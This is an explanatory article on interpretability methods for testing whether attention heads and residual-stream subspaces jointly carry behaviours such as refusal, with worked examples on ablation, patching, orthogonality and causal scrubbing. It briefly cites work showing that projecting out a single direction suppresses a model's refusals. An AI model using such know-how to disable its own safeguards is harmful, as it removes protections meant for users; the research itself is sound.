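# Model behaviours carried jointly by attention heads and residual subspaces: how the claim is stated and tested

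## Attention heads, the residual stream and its subspaces

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain that computation by its internal parts. They tend to attribute a behaviour either to attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, or to directions in the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

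Some researchers claim that a set of attention heads H and a subspace S of the residual stream together carry a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or agreeing with a user who is wrong. S is often said to be orthogonal to something else. This joint claim is doubtful if the behaviour survives removing H and S, or if removing other parts does just as much damage. Testing it therefore requires knowing exactly what is deleted when a head is removed and what is deleted when a direction is removed. The two are easy to confuse because both operations subtract something from the same vector.

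### The residual stream as a sum

The standard account comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They worked on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers (the blocks of a transformer that process each position by itself), but the basic sum holds in ordinary models too. At each position the stream starts as an embedding x₀, a vector that stands for the token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. After the last layer the stream is

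x = x₀ + (the writes of all heads) + (the outputs of all MLP layers).

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns x into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that layer 3 adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream and every matrix that touches it would give the same model. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream instead of interpreting individual coordinates.

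Most transformers apply layer normalisation to the stream vector before each read, which keeps the reads from being perfectly linear. Most of the operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division by the vector's size cannot, so deleting one contribution slightly changes the scale of all the others.

### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head performs two operations. It first chooses where to read: for a position i it scores i and each earlier position j, using the two stream vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one. It then determines what to write. It multiplies each x_j by a value matrix W_V, averages the results with those weights, and multiplies the average by its own slice of the output matrix W_O:

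r_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, and the head write is h_i = W_O^h r_i.

The two operations use different weights, so two heads can read from the same position and write quite different vectors.

Software usually stacks the r vectors of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large W_O, without computing each head's write separately. Splitting W_O into blocks of columns, one per head, shows that the product equals Σ_h W_O^h r^h, the sum of the heads' individual writes.

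The slice W_O^h has d_model rows, one for each dimension of the stream, and d_head columns. Whatever the head reads, it writes a combination of those columns. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d_model = 768 and d_head = 64, so each head can write only into a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream.

Twelve such spaces would just fit in 768 dimensions without overlapping. The 144 heads of the whole model would need 9,216 dimensions, so heads in different layers must share directions. Heads within one layer seem to share them as well. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to undo over 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the output, whereas MLP outputs required 95.3%. The paper attributes the lower figure for attention largely to W_O and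 offers overlap between the heads' subspaces as an intuitive explanation.

Attention heads that share a mechanism for selecting where to read may still write in largely different directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters in which several heads of one layer attend to the previous token. Deleting a single component of the query weights that spans those heads sharply cut attention to recent tokens in all of them. Yet the subspaces the heads wrote to overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly more. The model is small, and the paper stresses that the effects are weak.

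### Subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector of length one. A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every linear combination of its members. To project onto a k-dimensional subspace S, a researcher picks k perpendicular unit vectors that span S and makes them the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ is then the projection onto S. For any residual stream vector x, Px is the part of x that lies in S, and x − Px is the rest.

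The rest is orthogonal (at right angles) to every vector in S. All such vectors form the orthogonal complement of S, which has d_model − k dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the orthogonal complement of a single direction has 767 dimensions, so knowing only that a subspace is orthogonal to some direction tells us very little about which subspace it is.

### Removing and replacing parts

Head ablation replaces what a head adds to the residual stream with something uninformative, most crudely zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. One likely reason is that later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over sentences of the same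 form with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is repeated. A researcher can also substitute the head's output on another input.

That average may be a large part of what a head does. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced every head in Pythia models (a family whose training checkpoints are public) with an average computed over a corpus for each type of token. The replacement did not change the loss early in training, but a gap opened around the time the models learned to repeat sequences from their context.

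Projection ablation replaces x with x − Px. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives a short proof that ablating a direction r̂ after every contribution to the residual stream is equivalent to removing r̂ from every matrix that writes to the stream. If x has no component along r̂ and a matrix W_out adds W_out t to it, removing the r̂ component from the sum leaves x + (W_out − r̂r̂ᵀW_out)t. This is the same result as removing r̂ from W_out beforehand.

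Zero is an arbitrary value here too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the remaining vector may not be a meaningful activation, and reports that the operation made one recurrent language model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

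1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the first run.

If copying a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run brings back "Paris", the component matters for the answer. The size of the measured effect also depends on how the input is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher when they added random noise to the subject's embedding than when they swapped in another landmark. One can also patch only a subspace by computing x_corrupt − Px_corrupt + Px_clean, where P projects onto that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) compares such patches along one dimension with patches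 of whole components.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

These interventions require a measure of the behaviour. The most common measure for single-token answers is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. This equals the difference of their log-probabilities, because softmax normalises both by the same total. On the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to other continuations.

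Those three numbers are all valid measures of the same behaviour, but an intervention can change them by very different amounts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that when a component adds 2 to a logit, the probability may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability changes very little when the probability is already close to 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which increases the natural logarithm of the probability by only 0.01 but the log-odds by about 9.2.

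Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so a head that works against that name could lower it by at most 0.03. They missed such a head when they measured probability but found it when they measured logit difference. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally.

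Refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) usually show in a whole reply, not in one token, so the natural measure is the share of many generated replies that show the behaviour. This rate is closest to what people care about, but it records only whether each reply shows the behaviour, so an ablation could halve a logit difference without changing a single answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends continuous measures for exploring and allows that discrete ones are suitable for confirming a finding.

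### A worked example

In this example, the residual stream has four dimensions, and a single layer has two heads, A and B, each with d_head = 2. Before the layer, the stream is x₀ = (2, 0, 0, 1), and the heads can read from two positions.

Head A puts weight 0.75 on the first position, where its value vector is (4, 0), and 0.25 on the second, where it is (0, 4). The weighted average is (3, 1). A's slice of W_O sends these two numbers to coordinates 1 and 2, so A writes (3, 1, 0, 0). Head B weights the two positions equally. Its value vectors there are (2, 0) and (2, 4), so their average is (2, 2). B's slice of W_O sends these numbers to coordinates 2 and 3, so B writes (0, 2, 2, 0). The stream after the layer is x = (5, 3, 2, 1).

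Let the logit difference be coordinate 1 plus coordinate 3, which gives 7. Let the direction of interest be u = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Projecting onto u replaces each of the first two coordinates with their average and sets the others to zero, so Px = (4, 4, 0, 0).

| Intervention | Stream afterwards | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3, 2, 1) | 7 |
| Set head A's write to zero | (2, 2, 2, 1) | 4 |
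| Remove u from the stream | (1, −1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Do both | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 |
| Remove u from head A's write only | (3, 1, 2, 1) | 5 |

Ablating head A deletes everything A wrote, including the part orthogonal to u, (1, −1, 0, 0), but leaves what x₀ and head B contributed along u. Removing u instead subtracts (1, 1, 0, 0) from x₀, (2, 2, 0, 0) from A's output and (1, 1, 0, 0) from B's, and leaves the orthogonal part of A's output in place.

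The drop is 3 when head A is ablated, 4 when direction u is ablated, and 5 when both are. The combined drop is less than 7 because both ablations delete A's write along u, which contributes 2. The last row of the table isolates this shared contribution.

The measured drop depends on the baseline, even in this small example. If head A's average write over other prompts were (2, 1, 0, 0), mean ablation would leave a logit difference of 6, a drop of 1, compared with a drop of 3 under zero ablation.

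The place in the code where one intervenes also matters. The layer's total output is (3, 3, 2, 0). If a programmer zeroes the first two entries, believing they belong to head A, the result is (0, 0, 2, 0). Removing only A's write would leave B's write, (0, 2, 2, 0), so the error also deletes half of what B contributed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes this error for GPT-2, where W_O mixes the heads' outputs before the attention block returns. Zeroing the head's slice of the input to W_O avoids the error.

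The example leaves out the later layers of a real model, which recompute their own writes from the altered stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, changed what a group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to, and needed to alter roughly 3–10% of heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They guess that later heads normally compensate for the change. A measured drop therefore reflects both the deletion and the rest of the model's response to it.

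### Which components, or which directions

The residual stream is like a table with a row for each component that writes to it and a column for each direction. Head ablation deletes rows, while projection ablation deletes columns, regardless of which components wrote to them. A large effect from projection ablation therefore does not show which heads wrote to the deleted directions, and a large effect from head ablation does not show which of the head's 64 dimensions mattered.

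The name-copying heads in GPT-2 small show why we need to know both which heads act and which direction they write in. To measure how strongly each head promoted a name, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of the head's output with the name's unembedding vector. For the heads they call Name Movers, this value rose with the head's attention to the name (correlation above 0.81 over 500 examples). Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer. Only the direction of the output distinguishes these two heads from the Name Movers.

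## What the joint claim says and what would refute it

The bare sentence "heads H and subspace S jointly carry refusal" is too loose to refute. If removing both lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 70%, one researcher can report a success, another a failure, and a third can try other layers until the drop looks larger. An experiment can count against the claim only if the researcher has fixed seven things before seeing the test results:

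- the behaviour metric, such as the share of replies that refuse, or a logit difference between two first words
- the input distribution, such as one-sentence English requests for help with a crime
- the head set H, by layer and head number
- the subspace S, as an explicit matrix of directions
- the layers and token positions at which the intervention acts
- the intervention, including the value that replaces whatever it removes
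- the effect threshold, such as "removing both must cut refusals by at least half"

Naming S takes more care than naming H. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in the preprint *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the study which traced refusal to a single direction used one vector in two ways. The effect of adding the vector to activations depended on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depended only on the line through it. Both interventions worked, but the first supports the claim that pushing the stream a certain distance causes refusal, and the second that deleting a line prevents it. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state what kind of object they extracted, how and where in the network they extracted it, and what they claim about it. The location matters because a direction found at layer 10 need not play the same role at layer 20, even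 though both streams have the same number of coordinates.

Removing S at every layer also removes it from the input to the heads in H, so the measured effect of removing S includes any resulting change in H. Removing S only after the last head in H has written its output leaves H's computation intact.

How high to set the threshold is partly an empirical question. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits, subnetworks that earlier work had credited with a task, against three strict standards. The circuit alone should beat the full model about as often as it loses to it. With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met all three standards.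 Among the four from trained models, a circuit for repeating earlier text met two and one for completing code documentation met one. The Mary and John circuit and a circuit for comparing years met none, although all four were far from random subnetworks. The joint claim will therefore almost certainly fail if it says that H and S do everything and the rest of the model does nothing, but it could hold if it says that they account for a stated share of the effect.

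### Four predictions

| Prediction | Experiment | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove H and S on the stated inputs | The behaviour falls by less than the threshold |
| Sufficiency | Copy H's writes and the part of the stream in S from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not | The behaviour does not appear |
| Added effect of the second part | Compare the pair with H alone and with S alone, both when removing and when restoring | One part alone does as much as the pair in both comparisons |
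| Specificity | Measure other behaviours under the same removal, and remove other heads and directions | Other behaviours suffer as much, or other parts do as much damage |

A claim can pass some of these tests and fail the rest. For example, removing twenty heads may abolish refusal because the model no longer produces sensible text, so the claim passes the test of necessity but fails the test of specificity. Even a removal that leaves other behaviour intact shows only that the model uses the information, not how it uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ablation in general.

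To test sufficiency, the researcher should insert values taken from a real run. Adding a large multiple of a direction often produces the behaviour as well, but Geiger and colleagues note that such steering can push activations outside the range that any input produces. It can also act through a part of the network whose value is the same on every input. Copying that part from one run into another would change nothing, so the model cannot be using it to tell inputs apart.

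Specificity needs a comparison set of random heads and directions, and the choice of that set can decide the outcome.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Researchers making a joint claim often add that two things are orthogonal, but they use the word for at least three relations, which lead to different predictions.

One condition is that S is orthogonal to what the heads in H write. If this means everything they could write, there may be no subspace that qualifies. Twelve heads of GPT-2 small can span the whole residual stream if their write spaces are independent, which leaves nothing for S. Smaller sets leave some room (three heads leave at least 576 dimensions), but the amount depends on the number of heads and not on the behaviour. The condition therefore has to concern the writes that the researcher measures on the stated inputs.

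Measured this way, orthogonality has a consequence that one can test. Let h be the combined write of H on a prompt and h̄ the average write that replaces it under mean ablation. Suppose that the metric is a linear function of the final stream, m = w·x, and that no later layer responds to the deletions. Then:

- removing H lowers the metric by w·(h − h̄)
- removing S lowers it by w·Px
- removing both lowers it by w·(h − h̄) + w·Px − w·P(h − h̄)

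The last term is the overlap, which an intervention can delete only once. In the earlier worked example, the overlap was head A's write along u. If S is orthogonal to the measured changes in H's writes, the overlap is zero and the direct effects add exactly. Any deviation from their sum must then come from later layers or from the metric. Reporting w·P(h − h̄) as well as an angle is useful because a small overlap can have a large effect if the metric is very sensitive to directions in S.

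"Orthogonal" can also mean that the same heads write two behaviours in perpendicular directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes attention head 9.6, in which one direction responds to the first token of a sequence, another to how salient an entity is, and a third to differences in meaning. These directions are singular vectors, which come from a standard matrix factorisation and are always perpendicular, even in an untrained head. The finding is therefore that separate functions line up with them. If such a claim is true, removing the head should damage all of its functions, while removing one direction should damage only one. Researchers have made similar claims about sycophancy and lying.

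Finally, several variables may occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, whichever heads write to them. In the preprint *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic sequences that five hidden processes generated together. The model saw one token per step, from a vocabulary of 433, and nothing in the data marked what each process had contributed. Each process has a three-dimensional latent state. Tracking the joint state requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process in its own orthogonal subspace requires only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10. Tracking the joint state would have needed 135 by the same measure.

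*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studied the same kind of process, with independent variables in orthogonal subspaces, and reports that separate subspaces do not imply separate heads. For a variable to be updated correctly, only the sum of all the heads' contributions to its subspace has to be right. Some heads specialise in one variable, some combine to update one, and some contribute to several. An orthogonal subspace for refusal would therefore be good evidence that one can edit refusal without editing other variables, but almost no evidence about which heads to put in H.

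### The cosine to expect by chance

Researchers usually support an orthogonality claim with a small cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one. But in high dimensions, nearly all pairs of vectors have a small cosine similarity. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed direction. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to one and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. That is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine no more than twice these values in magnitude.

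A cosine of 0.03 in GPT-2 small is thus typical of two unrelated directions. It is compatible with orthogonality but is not evidence that training pushed the two apart. A cosine of 0.1 in a model with 4,096 dimensions is more than six times the chance size, so the two directions are probably related. Even so, each accounts for only 1% of the other's squared length. Whether to call them orthogonal depends on the tolerance in the claim.

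Chance values are larger between a vector and a subspace than between two vectors. A random vector has on average k/d of its squared length in a given k-dimensional subspace. For the 64-dimensional write space of a head in GPT-2 small, this is 8.3%, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.29 between the vector and its projection onto the subspace. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) therefore compares the overlap between heads with a reference distribution from random subspaces. Chance values also rise because real activations do not spread evenly over all d dimensions. If the relevant vectors vary mostly within 300 dimensions, the chance cosine between two vectors is closer to 0.058 than to 0.036.

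### Why orthogonal directions still interact

Two parts that are orthogonal in the stream can still affect each other as soon as a later layer reads the stream.

Normalisation is the simplest way that deleting one part of the stream can change the reading of another. Take a stream with two coordinates, (3, 4), and divide it by its length to get (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the second coordinate first gives (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after division. The first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1, although the deletion was orthogonal to it. The effect is usually much smaller in a real model, where deleting a part that holds 1% of the squared length scales everything else up by about 0.5%.

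Later layers also read the stream through matrices that change the angles between directions. A value matrix in GPT-2 small maps 768 dimensions to 64, so at most 64 of the stream's perpendicular directions can remain perpendicular after the read. If the matrix were random, two perpendicular directions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√64, or 0.125, after the read. A nonlinear step can then make one part's effect depend on the other. Suppose H writes an amount a along one direction and S contains an amount b, where each amount is 1 when present and 0 when missing. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Attention scores can create a similar dependence, because they multiply a query that may come from one direction by a key that may come from the other.

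*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that training does not settle what a right angle means for the final vectors that produce the logits. Let λ be the model's vector for the context and γ(y) its vector for word y, so that the logit of y is λ·γ(y). Replacing every γ(y) by Aγ(y) and λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves all logits the same but can change the angles between word vectors. For example, A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71.

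Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to, are orthogonal. They estimate it as γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. They acknowledge that their conditions allow a family of such inner products and that they have no principle for picking one. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise a sharper objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found the reported orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. Multiplying by the inverse covariance spreads the vectors out evenly, which by itself tends to push them towards right angles.

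Angles are somewhat more meaningful in the residual stream between layers. Yao and colleagues show that angles between the queries or keys inside a head are arbitrary, because one can change the query and key matrices together without changing any attention score. That change does not affect the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there. Some claims about the stream also need no inner product. If a later layer reads the stream through a vector r, and h is a head write, then r·h = 0 means that this read does not pick up the write. This stays true under any change of coordinates that preserves the model, whereas a cosine between two head writes can change. Where possible, it is better to define S by what later layers read and to report dot products between those reading vectors and the writes of H.

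### The four-condition design

Angles alone cannot show how two parts work together. For that, the researcher measures the behaviour in four conditions on the same prompts: intact, without H, without S, and without both. Let Δ(H) be the drop from removing H, Δ(S) the drop from removing S, and Δ(H,S) the drop from removing both. The interaction is

I = Δ(H,S) − Δ(H) − Δ(S).

The following invented cases all start from a logit difference of 6.

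| Case | Without H | Without S | Without both | Δ(H) | Δ(S) | Δ(H,S) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Series | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Backup | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |

If the two parts are independent, each contributes its own share of the behaviour. If they work in series, the behaviour needs both, so removing the second after the first has no further effect. If they are backups for each other, either one is enough, and a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

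The phrase "jointly carry" fits all three patterns. A claim that doesn't specify the pattern is compatible with any value of I, so the claim should state the expected sign of I as well as the threshold.

Removal cannot distinguish between two arrangements that both look like series. H and S may hold separate pieces of information that a later layer combines, or the heads in H may write a signal into S, so that the researcher has found the same signal at two points on its path. To tell these apart, one can instead start from a corrupted run in which the behaviour is absent and restore H, S or both.

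| Arrangement | Drop when removing H / S / both | Gain when restoring H / S / both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 2 / 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 / 5 |
| A later layer needs both | 6 / 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| H writes the signal into S | 6 / 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 / 6 |
| Backups | 0 / 0 / 6 | 6 / 6 / 6 |

If H writes the signal into S, then S adds nothing to H, and H adds nothing to S. Knowing which heads write to which subspace is still useful, but H and S describe the same contribution. S can then be orthogonal to what H writes only if the signal passes through other components. Measured orthogonality therefore supports a joint claim by ruling out that H writes the signal directly into S.

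### Floors, ceilings and scales

The sign of I can also result from the choice of metric, for example when H and S contribute independently to the log-odds that the model refuses but the researcher counts refusals.

| | Intact | Without H | Without S | Without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effects, log-odds | 3 | −3 | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| Same, refusal rate | 95.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.01% | −85.8 points |
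| Small effects, log-odds | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, refusal rate | 99.8% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 50.0% | +40.8 points |

In the upper pair of rows, removing one part already takes the rate almost to zero. Removing the second can hardly lower it further, so independent parts look as if they were in series. In the lower pair, the rate starts so close to 100% that removing one part hardly lowers it, so independent parts look like backups.

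Log-odds avoid the distortion here because the example assumes that effects add on that scale. There is some reason to expect this for a logit difference, since the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, but less for the rate of refusal over whole replies. Measured rates near zero also can't be converted reliably to log-odds. If 200 prompts yield no refusals, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or log-odds of −4.2, and the experiment cannot distinguish that from the −9 in the table.

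The sign of I sometimes does not depend on the metric's scale. If neither removal alone changes the metric but both together do, I is positive under any rescaling that preserves order. If each removal alone lowers the metric as far as both together do, I is negative under any such rescaling, but the same pattern appears when the metric has reached its floor. To rule out a floor, the researcher can check that another intervention lowers the metric further than removing H does, or remove only half of H's write and half of the part in S so that the metric stays in its middle range.

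### Turning the claim into permitted swaps

The four conditions test whether H and S matter, but not whether they carry the information the researcher attributes to them. To test that, the researcher must specify what each part represents, and therefore which activations one could exchange without changing the behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this idea into a procedure. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and a map from the nodes of the simpler graph to those of the model. The hypothesis permits replacing an activation that supposedly represents a feature with the same activation from any other input where the feature has the same value. It also permits replacing any activation that supposedly doesn't matter with its value on any other input. The algorithm works backwards from the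 output, makes as many of these replacements as possible at once, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

A researcher might claim that heads H and subspace S carry whether a request is harmful, and that refusal depends on nothing else. To test this, the researcher splits the residual stream into H's writes, the part of the remainder that lies in S, and everything else. If the claim is true, the model should still refuse a request about explosives when H's writes are replaced with those from a request about poison, the part in S with that from a request about fraud, and everything else with that from a question about gardening. If the model stops refusing, the claim is false or incomplete.

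Redwood Research prefer resampling over zero or mean ablation because the claim is that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would run unchanged without it. Resampling replaces the component's activation with one from another input, which keeps its usual size and variation and breaks only its link with the current prompt.

One of the hypotheses they tested was close to a joint claim. It concerned a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and it held that an early head writes the proportion of opening parentheses into one direction of the residual stream, where two later heads read it. Combined with a claim about which heads pass information to the output, this hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance. Adding a detailed account of one more head reduced the figure to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has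 more chances to be wrong. For heads that continue repeated sequences in a two-layer model, the textbook account recovered only 35%, and reaching 86% required several more pathways. One of the researchers later commented that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. A joint claim about a large chat model will probably lose a good deal of performance too, which is another reason to fix the threshold early.

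Causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues' framework, adds swaps that should change the output in a predicted way. The researcher writes down a small causal model with named variables and assigns each variable to its own part of the network. An interchange intervention patches one part's activations from a source input into a run on a base input. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the small model and checks whether the two outputs agree.

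Suppose the claim is that H carries whether the user asks for instructions, S carries whether the topic is dangerous, and the model refuses only when both are true. The base prompt asks how to bake bread, and the source prompt asks for a summary of a news report about a bombing. The model should answer both. Copying only S from the source into the base combines a request for instructions with a dangerous topic, so the model should refuse. If only H or both are copied, it should still answer. These predictions are more distinctive than any that an ablation yields.

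The share of swaps in which the network and the small model agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher set a cutoff above which the small model counts as an approximate abstraction. The cutoff must be compared with the score of a network that ignores the swap. If both variables in the example are true half the time, independently of each other, copying S should change the answer in only a quarter of the pairs, so such a network would still score 75%. Scoring only the pairs in which the answer should change avoids this problem. The parts of the network assigned to different variables also may not overlap, so if H writes into S, the researcher must decide which variable to assign that portion to.

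Causal scrubbing only exchanges inputs that give a variable in the simpler model the same value, so passing does not show whether changing that value would change the behaviour as predicted. Redwood Research also point out that if two features always occur together in the data, passing does not show which one the activations represent. For example, if every harmful request in the test set is also a request for instructions, H could carry either feature. They add that an incomplete hypothesis can pass. If it ignores heads that work against the behaviour, scrambling those heads may improve performance and hide what the hypothesis leaves out.

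A failed swap refutes the claim only for the named H and S. A different set of heads, or a subspace with one more dimension, might still pass. A Stanford AI Lab article on causal abstraction acknowledges that researchers must choose which assignments of variables to test, and that a wrong choice can miss causal structure that is present.

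## Finding the heads when several share the work

Researchers have to name the heads in a joint claim before testing it. They usually choose them by scoring every head in the model and keeping those with the highest scores. This works well when each head makes a separate contribution. But when several heads do the same job, removing any one of them may change nothing, so they all score low and are left out.

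### Four ways to score a head

| Method | What a high score means | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | The behaviour weakens without the head | Heads with a working backup |
| Activation patching | The head's write alone restores part of the behaviour | Heads that need a partner, and heads that write the same thing in both runs |
| Path patching | The head directly affects a chosen later head, or the output | Effects that travel by other routes |
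| Write-norm difference | The head's average write differs between two sets of prompts | Whether any later layer reads the difference |

In single-head ablation, the researcher removes each head in turn and records the drop in the behaviour. A small drop can mean that the head does nothing or that later layers made up for its absence.

Activation patching runs the other way and copies one head's write from the clean run into the corrupted run. With m as the behaviour metric, the usual score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

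recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

The recovery score is hard to interpret when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. In the preprint *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that sorts jets (sprays of particles from a collider) into those that come from top quarks and those that don't. Its main layers contain 16 attention heads. The average logit difference was 0.021 on intact inputs and 0.089 on corrupted ones, a gap of −0.068. Head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) had a recovery score of 4.25, but this corresponds to a shift of only about 0.29 in the logit difference. Zeroing the same head lowered the logit difference on top-quark jets by 1.49. The two methods also gave conflicting results for head L1H3. It ranked second of the 16 by ablation, but its recovery score was −2.48, meaning that copying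 its output moved the logit difference further from its clean value.

Path patching measures which route an effect takes. To find out how a sender head affects a receiver head directly, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and store what every head writes.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's write from the altered prompt, hold all other heads at their original writes, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
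3. Run the original prompt once more, feed the receiver the recorded input, and measure the change in the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, taking the output as the receiver, and then worked backwards to the heads that influence what the Name Movers attend to. The method is laborious because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Path patching also holds other heads fixed by design, so its results can't predict the effect of removing the sender and letting the rest of the model respond.

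Rai and Ganguly used a variant that takes less compute: it stops at the receiver and measures the length of the change in the receiver's output. By this measure, L0H1 changed three heads in the next layer by 1.19 to 1.45, and a head in the last of these layers by 1.35. These changes show that information reaches the later heads, but not that the answer depends on it.

The write-norm difference requires no intervention. It is the length of the difference between a head's average write over prompts that show the behaviour and its average write over comparable prompts that do not. It scores every head at once but ignores the direction of the change. Suppose the logit difference depends only on the first of two coordinates, and head A's average write changes by (0, 5) while head B's changes by (2, 0). A scores 5 and B scores 2, although only B affects the behaviour.

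Attribution methods correct for this by multiplying the change in a write by the model's estimated sensitivity to it. In the example, A scores 0 and B scores 2. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used such a method to find heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. For each connection between two components, they multiplied the change in the sender's write by the gradient of the output with respect to the receiver's input, averaged over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. This approximates path patching without a separate run for every connection.

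The heads that such a score identifies still depend on the choice of prompts. Park and colleagues contrasted answers that begin like a reasoning model's ("Okay, so I have this problem ...") with answers that begin like the base model's ("To determine the molecular ..."). A head that responds only to the change in style would also receive a high score.

### Which value to put in the head's place

A head's write on a prompt x is its average write over some reference prompts, μ, plus its deviation from that average, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x). Resample ablation inserts the head's write on another prompt x′, which is μ + δ(x′), so it keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with δ(x′).

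Resampling, averaged over many draws of x′, would give the same result as mean ablation if the metric were linear and no later layer responded. The results differ in real models because later layers are nonlinear. The average write may also be a vector that the head never produces on any prompt, whereas a resampled write always comes from an actual prompt.

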